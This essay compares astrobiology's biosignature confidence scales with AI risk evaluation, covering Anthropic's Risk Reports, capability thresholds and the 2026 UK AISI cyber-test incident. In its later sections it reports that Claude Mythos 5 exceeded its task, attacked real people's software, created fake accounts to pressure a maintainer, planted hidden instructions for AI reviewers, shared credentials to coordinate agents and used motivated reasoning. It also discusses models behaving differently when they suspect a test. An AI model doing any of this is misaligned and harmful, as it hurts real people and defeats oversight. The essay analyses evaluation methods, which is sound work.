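The find reaches level 3. Heat or acid can produce the same minerals without life, but the rock shows no sign of either. Organic compounds might also drive the reactions that form these minerals at low temperatures, and nobody knows whether the ones in this rock could have done so. Scientists could study the rock much more thoroughly in laboratories on Earth than with a rover. Perseverance has sealed a piece of it in a tube, but in January 2026 the US Congress declined to fund NASA's existing plan to bring the rover's samples to Earth. Cheyava Falls therefore remains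 a potential biosignature. It counts as a full biosignature under Catling's definition, but not yet under the one Gillen and colleagues propose.

A claim at a higher level isn't necessarily more likely to be true. Arthur and colleagues think the claim of phosphine on Venus arguably reached level 4, because chemists had rejected so many non-biological sources. Yet they consider life there quite unlikely, since Venus is extremely hot and has very little water. A claim can also lose its level, so the comparison with flight equipment is imperfect. The phosphine claim would drop off the scale if the signal turned out to be sulfur dioxide.

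### Ladders and questions

The Ladder of Life Detection, which Marc Neveu and colleagues published in 2018, ranks features that a space mission could look for. The bottom rung is signs that a place is habitable, such as liquid water. The higher rungs are suspicious materials such as complex organic molecules, then metabolism, then growth and reproduction, with Darwinian evolution at the top. Neveu and colleagues also considered how well instruments could measure each feature and how easily lifeless processes could imitate it.

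The Ladder is most useful to people choosing instruments for a mission, while CoLD is for scientists who already have a result. The minerals in Cheyava Falls would probably belong somewhere in the middle of the Ladder, as possible waste products of metabolism. Careful checking would not change their position there, but it is the only way for a finding to move up the CoLD scale. Gillen and colleagues object that Neveu's group also counts concentrations of useful elements such as phosphorus as biosignatures, when these show at most that life could survive somewhere.

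The *Community Report from the Biosignatures Standards of Evidence Workshop* proposes five questions instead of levels. Scientists would assess whether the signal is real, whether they have identified it correctly, whether something lifeless could have produced it, whether life would be likely to produce it there, and whether independent evidence agrees. A team could then report progress on one question even if it was stuck on another. The National Academies reviewed the proposal and found the questions clear and valuable, but thought getting everyone to adopt any single framework would be hard.

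### The probability behind a level

A CoLD level records which checks scientists have done, not how probable life is. Quanta Magazine's *Doubts grow about the biosignature approach to alien hunting* (2024) explains that this probability also depends on how likely life is to have arisen on the planet and how likely a lifeless planet is to produce the signal. Suppose life produces a certain signal on 90% of inhabited planets, and scientists have ruled out every known lifeless source, so the claim has reached level 4. The table shows how probable life is under different assumptions about the other two quantities.

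| | An unknown process produces the signal on 1% of lifeless planets | On 0.1% of lifeless planets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 planet in 100 has life | 48% | 90% |
| 1 planet in 10,000 has life | 0.9% | 8% |

The same level could therefore mean a probability anywhere from below 1% to 90%, depending on numbers nobody knows. Foote, Sinhadc and colleagues (2022), in *False positives and the challenge of testing the alien hypothesis*, conclude that scientists can be highly confident they have detected life only if they already had good reason to expect it or if the signal isn't open to false positives.

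The philosopher Peter Vickers and colleagues have criticised level 4 in particular. As The Conversation's *How to prove you've discovered alien life* explains, excluding the known sources means little until researchers have thoroughly explored the possible ones. A claim about a gas that few chemists have studied could reach level 4 faster than one about oxygen, because it would have fewer known sources to exclude.

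Vickers and colleagues suggest borrowing an approach from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). IPCC authors rate how good the evidence is and how far experts agree, then combine the two ratings into a confidence level, such as "medium confidence". They give a numerical probability only when they think the evidence is good enough. This approach wouldn't reveal an unknown source either, but experts could say that their confidence was low because few people had looked for one.

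Supporters of step scales can reply that the purpose is to keep public claims in proportion to the evidence. Readers could easily have mistaken the "three sigma" reported in the K2-18b claim for the chance of life. They would have been less likely to misread a statement that the claim was at level 1 of 7 because astronomers still disagreed about whether the gas was there. The National Academies also think such scales help scientists explain complicated findings to journalists and the public. This is a good defence as long as people treat a level as a list of completed checks. The scale would mislead anyone who read "level 4 of 7" as a 57% chance of life.

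### Anthropic's move from levels to arguments

Until February 2026 Anthropic used levels too, but its Responsible Scaling Policy specified the safeguards a model would need at each level and implied that the company would pause if it couldn't provide them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped the commitment to pause and no longer specified safeguards so far ahead. Anthropic kept its existing protections and still has capability thresholds, but the policy now centres on a Risk Report, which the company has promised to publish every three to six months. In it Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models and argues for its decision to continue developing and releasing them.

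According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic has also moved the strictest security standards from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry.

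The company also argued that the old levels gave it a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because admitting it could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Astrobiologists are instead tempted to declare a detection, because a scientist whose claim reached level 7 would be famous.

One advantage of an argument over a level is that readers can see where they disagree. In the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section on models that might pursue goals of their own is built from eight numbered claims, so a critic can dispute one and accept the rest. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and another is that the company has thought of enough ways things could go wrong. A list of limitations follows, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

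The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic decides for itself whether its argument is good enough. The old levels were meant to force the company to keep a difficult promise or admit to breaking it. A company can always find an argument that convinces itself if the stakes are high enough. Mowshowitz also points out that nothing in the new policy automatically stops a release, whatever a Risk Report concludes.

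Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, share some of these worries. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The new system also relies largely on self-reporting. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and its policy requires independent review only in narrow circumstances. Yet after studying the change, they came to view it more favourably, because they would rather have an honest policy than a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones, so its commitment to pause had always been conditional.

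The first two Risk Reports provide evidence for both sides. Anthropic showed METR some unpublished material and let it review the February report's argument that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) wrote in its original review that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Outsiders could hardly have made such a specific criticism if Anthropic had stated only a level.

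The August report then disclosed that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons had not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges there. The setting that switched off the filters had also switched off the logging that would have flagged dangerous conversations. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it corrected its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low".

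This resembles the unknown sources that trouble astrobiologists. February's argument failed because Anthropic hadn't considered those platforms, and checking the dangers it had listed would not have revealed the mistake. Anthropic wrote that it now considered other unknown faults more likely. It deserves credit for publishing the correction, but readers of the February report could not have discovered the problem themselves. Since April, the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, but by mid-August it had not done so.

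Arguments can also leave probabilities unstated. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The change reflected greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, though Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low". Without a number for each term, a reader can't tell whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

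### The verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that it had not crossed the company's higher biology threshold, which concerns replacing rare experts in developing new weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence. Anthropic gave participants up to 16 hours to work with the model on a scenario about either rare-earth metals or viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in that time without the model.

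Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. If the participants used all 16 hours, or two working days, the new model made them about 7.5 times as fast. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated how original its ideas were, cited papers of only superficial relevance and misjudged which technical details mattered.

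Anthropic's conclusion follows reasonably well from this. The model is a very fast assistant, but a team that relied on its judgment instead of an expert's would probably fail. Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but complains that Anthropic didn't say what higher score would have changed it. He also expects that after several modest improvements, some model will suddenly succeed, or someone will find a way around the models' weaknesses. He is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

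That doubt is justified because the case for safety depends heavily on the model's poor judgment. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the verdict on the previous model also rested mostly on mistakes people noticed while testing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reported "some uncertainty". A later model with better judgment would already have the speed, so the danger could increase much more than its test scores did. To get earlier warning, Anthropic could test judgment separately and pair the model with people who know its usual mistakes and can correct them.

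Mowshowitz also rejects Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research, which is based on a doubling of progress. Anthropic reached this judgment even though METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. When the range of an estimate includes the threshold, a yes or no gives readers very little information, and they need to see the reasoning.

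### A seven-level scale for an AI finding

The scale below is adapted from CoLD as an illustration, and AI developers do not use it. It grades the finding from AISI's Zero Energy test that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened company network unaided.

| Level | What evaluators must show | The Astra finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model did something that the ability would explain | Yes, in all 12 completed runs |
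| 2 | Leaked answers and faults in the test didn't produce the result | Partly: the network was new, but a configuration mistake gave the model extra access |
| 3 | The model could have used the ability under the test conditions | Yes, it had the time and tools |
| 4 | All known alternative explanations are implausible | Mostly: the builders had planted no way in, but the extra access made the task easier |
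| 5 | A different kind of test gives the same answer | Yes, OpenAI had Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system |
| 6 | New tests exclude explanations that people proposed after the announcement | Not yet: AISI still has to test the two starting points separately |
| 7 | The model shows the ability in the real world, as predicted | Not for whole company networks |

A strict grader would leave the finding at level 1 because the configuration mistake was a fault in the test, while a more lenient one would put it at level 5. Level 1 is plainly too low for a model that got through every time and also broke into a browser. CoLD's steps are in this order because it makes little sense to ask what produced a signal that may be contamination. But evaluators often learn about an ability from several imperfect tests at once, and a fault in one doesn't necessarily invalidate the others.

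Level 7 fits AI worst because it requires observing the predicted behavior. Astronomers would welcome such an observation of a living planet, but a company shouldn't wait to see its model attack a hospital. For hacking, the owner of a real network can provide a safe substitute by inviting the model to attack it. Nobody can offer an equivalent test for a biological weapon, so a company should never have to wait for a finding about one to reach level 7 before acting on it.

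The scale also has no place for a verdict like the one on Mythos 5.2. A model at level 1 might have had months of expert testing or only an afternoon of it, and a reader could easily take the low number to mean the model was safe. A developer that wanted to grade such verdicts would need a separate scale for how thoroughly its testers had searched.

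## Where the comparison between life and AI capability breaks down

The comparison between astrobiology and AI evaluation supports an argument about how to assess risk:

1. Attempts to define life have stalled.
2. Astrobiologists went on searching for life anyway, using criteria and measures instead of a definition.
3. Attempts to define intelligence have stalled in much the same way.
4. So people who assess AI risk can look for dangerous capabilities without defining intelligence.

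The conclusion is right, but AI evaluators have better reasons to believe it than the example of astrobiology.

The argument in this form is an inference from the two literatures. The philosopher Šekrst (2026) comes closest to publishing it in *Astrobiology and the Transformation of Scientific Epistemology*, but gives the parallel with AI only a few paragraphs of a chapter about how astrobiologists justify their claims. Šekrst says both fields deal with "black boxes", since AI models gain unexpected abilities through processes nobody can fully explain, and alien minds might be just as opaque. In both fields, the same evidence can fit several explanations, which philosophers call underdetermination. Researchers also test machines with tasks designed for people and search other planets for Earth's chemistry. Šekrst calls this "conceptual speciesism" and expects it to cause false negatives.

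Šekrst suggests that astrobiologists may be developing methods that will be essential for understanding artificial minds. The chapter doesn't discuss thresholds or any actual test of an AI model, so it is unclear which methods would carry over. The charge of conceptual speciesism also matters less for dangerous capabilities than for intelligence. A hacking test, for example, uses human-built networks because those are the networks people want to protect.

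### Testing the premises

Few astrobiologists would dispute that efforts to define life have stalled. *Climates of Terrestrial Exoplanets and Biosignatures* (2026) says the definition is still debated, and that the gradual transition from chemistry to life leaves a grey area between the two.

The search for life only partly continued after Viking's confusing result. *Life on Venus?* says that nobody tried to investigate life beyond Earth until the 1996 claim about the Martian meteorite, and that researchers then looked for liquid water instead of trying to detect life directly. This overstates the pause, since the Galileo spacecraft tested its instruments on Earth in 1990, but scientists did mostly move to an easier question after Viking. Lawmakers have made a similar move by using computing power to decide which AI models to regulate. Both measures can give false positives, because a planet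 with liquid water may be lifeless and a model trained with enormous computing power may be harmless.

Astrobiologists' most reliable tests also assume a good deal about what life is. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Detecting Extraterrestrial Life in Exploration Missions* finds that only three of the methods it considers cannot give false positives: growing organisms on a solid culture, sequencing DNA and measuring ATP. All three work only if the organisms are much like those on Earth.

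Psychologists have not agreed on a definition of intelligence, but intelligence plays a different role in AI evaluation than life does in astrobiology. Astrobiologists want to find life itself, and a gas interests them only as evidence of it. Evaluators who test whether a model can hack want to know about that ability, so they could ignore the definition of intelligence even if psychologists agreed on one.

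### A search that has not yet succeeded

Nobody has confirmed a detection of life beyond Earth. *Prospects for detecting signs of life on exoplanets in the JWST era* warns that astronomers using the James Webb Space Telescope may never be able to claim definitively that they have found a gas made by life. The main reason is the risk of false positives on planets whose environments are unknown, but there are also few suitable planets to observe and their signals are weak. The history of astrobiology therefore shows that people can organise a search for life without defining it, choose instruments and learn from the results, but not that such a search succeeds.

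Astrobiologists haven't detected life beyond Earth, but that isn't strong evidence against their method, because there may be no life within reach. AI evaluators don't need to rely on astrobiology's record, since they have detected dangerous capabilities themselves. AISI watched both Astra models get through the Zero Energy network, and OpenAI's experts had Astra take over a hardened browser. Evaluators can learn from astrobiologists mostly about how promising results turn out to be wrong.

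### Smith and Mathis's case against the search

*The Futility of Exoplanet Biosignatures* (Harrison Smith and Mathis, 2022) argues that astronomers can't detect life on exoplanets without a theory of what life is. Smith and Mathis point out that a telescope is far more likely to detect an odd mixture of gases than "a writhing octopus", and that anything less conclusive than the octopus will leave astrobiologists doubtful. To resolve the doubt, scientists would need a theory that separates what life does from what lifeless matter does, because without one they have only features that living and lifeless things share.

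A shared feature can still be evidence, but to weigh it, astronomers need probabilities that nobody knows. *Exoplanet Biosignatures* (2017) says that without a theory of life's origins, nobody can calculate how likely life is to arise. On present knowledge, the probability could be close to 0 or close to 1. The philosopher Peter Vickers told Quanta Magazine that the probability of a lifeless planet producing a given signal could also be almost anything from 0 to 1.

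*A Terminology and Quantitative Framework for Assessing the Habitability* (Apai, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) reports that Smith and Mathis think the cost of missions to search for biosignatures can't be justified until scientists have clear hypotheses to test about living planets.

Wong and colleagues give a historical example that seems to support this view. For centuries people blamed infections on miasma, or bad air, and they recognised microbes as the cause only after scientists developed cell theory and germ theory. But in the 1850s, before most doctors accepted germ theory, John Snow compared London households supplied by two water companies. Customers of the company that drew water from a sewage-polluted stretch of the Thames died of cholera far more often. Snow couldn't show what in the water was killing them, but he could tell from the comparison which supply was dangerous.

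Kipping's proposal to compare two groups of planets applies Snow's method to astronomy. It is the best reply to Smith and Mathis, because it deals with causes nobody has thought of. But Snow could find out which company supplied each house's water, whereas astronomers would have to guess which planets have more life. To do that, they would need at least a rough theory of where life arises or how it spreads.

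Other researchers would rely on a thorough understanding of lifeless planets. *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability* recommends modelling how fast a planet would gain and lose each gas without biology, then looking for gases that are far more abundant than the model predicts. But *Exoplanet Biosignatures* concedes that we don't know even what Earth would be like without life. Likavčan suggests that agnostic biosignatures can make up for the missing theory, but researchers have had to calibrate the best-developed of these, the assembly index, on life from Earth.

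These replies show that Smith and Mathis's conclusion is too strong, although their doubts about exoplanets are reasonable. They still recommend looking for life in the solar system and searching for signs of technology, as well as studying the principles of life on Earth and building life in the laboratory. Astronomers can also act on inconclusive evidence. The astrobiologist Sarah Rugheimer told Quanta that finding oxygen, methane, water and carbon dioxide together on an exoplanet would call for "very expensive champagne", though not necessarily for a public announcement.

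Their argument has little force against tests of AI capability, because evaluators who watch a model take over a network have directly observed the ability they were looking for. It has much more force against tests of propensity. A model that holds back because it is well trained looks the same as one that holds back because it has recognised a test, and nobody has a theory for reliably telling them apart.

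### Which differences help AI evaluators

AI evaluators' biggest advantage is that they can rerun a test and change one thing at a time. Each Viking lander had only a few scoops of soil. Šekrst adds that later spacecraft may have contaminated Mars with microbes from Earth, in which case nobody can repeat the experiments on an untouched planet. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) could take a model back to the moment before an attack, change the information it had and let it run again.

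Developers can also train a model to have a certain ability and check that their test detects it, whereas nobody can make an inhabited planet to calibrate a telescope. But developers can contaminate a test by accident, and they may know things that outside evaluators don't. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI, for example, suspect that training methods that favour completing tasks contributed to the behaviour they studied, but they call their evidence indirect because they lack information about the training.

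AI is harder to study because it changes quickly. Scientists still learn from Viking's 1976 data because Mars has hardly changed since, but a test of one AI model may reveal little about the next. In UK AISI's simulations, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, and the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the opposite trend in OpenAI's models, with Astra carrying out such attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

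A more serious problem is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested, while a planet's atmosphere doesn't change when someone points a telescope at it. In another set of tests, AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 tried to sabotage safety research unprompted. But it couldn't rule out that the models had detected the tests and behaved differently as a result.

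Finally, evaluators can check their conclusions against what models later do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 stored transcripts of hacking tests found three cases of Claude models getting into real systems without permission. The search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as severe.

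Astronomers can reanalyse old data too, but they can't visit K2-18b to find out who was right. The drawback is that such checks come after the event. The fourth case dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

The comparison with astrobiology makes capability testing look harder than it is, because evaluators can repeat their experiments and often observe the ability directly. It also understates the difficulty of propensity testing, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, a problem astronomers have never faced with planets.

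### What a list of capabilities misses

Evaluators can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

An incident at UK AISI in July 2026 shows what a list can miss. According to its *Incident Report*, the security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving AISI's research systems during a routine hacking test. Some of the models in the test had taken action against real people and organisations without being asked. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that AISI called this "a shift in the risk landscape" because the harm didn't depend on anyone deliberately misusing a model.

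OpenAI's policy already covered models that attack on their own, and the Hugging Face break-in had become public a week earlier. But in the worst case at AISI, Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a programmer. An evaluator who listed only technical hacking skills would have left out this tactic.

Some abilities matter only when several agents interact. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes a run in which an agent using Mythos 5 deliberately published the login details of its own account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Other agents taking the same test could then use the account, and the first agent later left instructions for coordinating. Testing a single agent in isolation would not have revealed this behaviour.

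Ziosi and colleagues note that a model's abilities also depend on its prompts, its tools and the other systems it interacts with. Evaluators can't test every combination. Ten abilities make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, before anyone varies the tools or the number of agents. Testing whole tasks, as AISI does with Zero Energy, reduces the problem because a model has to combine many skills to succeed, but someone still has to choose the tasks.

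### Telling a model that its target is real

A list of capabilities also leaves out propensity, which was the main concern in the AISI incident. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet and ran without its usual hacking safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

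In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. It also planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistants that might review the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. The model had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the test.

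In an investigation published in October, Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 had made a mistake and would have stopped if it had known the truth. During a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and made up to 16 edits, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it about the maintainer.

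With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of its task. But its attack rate didn't fall, and even with 16 edits it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that an attack would harm real people. Testing whether a model understands its situation is therefore a poor way to predict what it will do.

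These reruns were simulated, so a model that thought its target was simulated would have been correct. This may have affected some results, but it doesn't easily explain why Mythos 5 said the person was real when asked and attacked anyway.

The model's reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated were also poor. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file called CLAUDE.md, but a human programmer who uses AI assistants might well have such a file. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have justified carrying on. They call this a form of motivated reasoning.

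Researchers gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the behaviour was unusual. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the challenge, and the main reason it gave in runs where it didn't complete an attack.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
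| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5's result is less reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have attacked. Low capability can therefore make a model's tendencies look safer than they are.

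Astra's 32% is harder to interpret, because 89% of its runs included a statement by Astra that its tool results were fabricated. The figure also contrasts with OpenAI's test of cheating at hacking tasks, in which Astra behaved better than Sol. Propensity may depend so much on the situation that no single test can measure it.

Newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the challenge was a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the change to better training. This is an example of the underdetermination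 that Šekrst describes, because both explanations predict fewer attacks in the test but different behaviour outside it.

### Where general concepts return

Evaluators who never ask whether a system is intelligent still use general concepts. Ziosi and colleagues, in their review of frontier AI, define it as general-purpose systems that can do a wide range of tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that a lack of "general capability" can't explain Mythos 5's bad reasoning, because less capable Claude models gave fewer invalid reasons. This argument requires only a rough ranking of the models, not a definition of intelligence.

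Thresholds for automated research require more than a short list of capabilities. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers would need so many different skills that it would come close to some definitions of AGI.

Astrobiologists have had a similar problem with the word "habitable". Apai and colleagues found that they couldn't define habitability for all possible life without defining life, so they ask instead how suitable a place, such as the Martian subsurface, is for a particular kind of organism. They combine two models to answer this. One describes the probable conditions in the place, and the other gives the probability that a particular metabolism would work under those conditions. Researchers can add other kinds of organism later.

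AI developers could divide up automated research in the same way, by estimating how likely a model is to succeed at each type of research job with given tools and time. But they would still have to decide how the jobs combine. A model that could do 95% of the work might speed up research enormously, or hardly at all if people had to do the slowest part.

A theory of intelligence would be most useful for forecasting abilities that no model has yet shown. Anyone who extends METR's time-horizon trend into next year must assume that the kinds of improvement that helped with the last set of tasks will also help with the next. A good theory might explain when this assumption fails. It might also show that any system with one ability must have another, so evaluators who found the first could expect the second.

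People can sometimes make good predictions without a theory. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used the pattern of the periodic table to predict the properties of an undiscovered element. Chemists found the element four years later and named it gallium. It took decades more before anyone could explain the pattern by the structure of atoms.

Scharf (2026), in *Astrobiology in the Time of Artificial Intelligence*, hopes that a model trained on enough data about living things might learn to recognise life without anyone having defined it, much as AI models already forecast the weather. But the weather models Scharf describes learned from numerical simulations that scientists had built using known physics, so they relied partly on theory. There is no comparable simulation of life in general, or of AI models that don't exist yet.

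A theory of intelligence would probably have been little help in predicting what Mythos 5 did. The model could work out that its target was real, and it attacked anyway. Predicting this behaviour requires understanding how training affects what a model does in situations training didn't cover. A theory of intelligence could explain what makes a system capable without explaining this effect of training.
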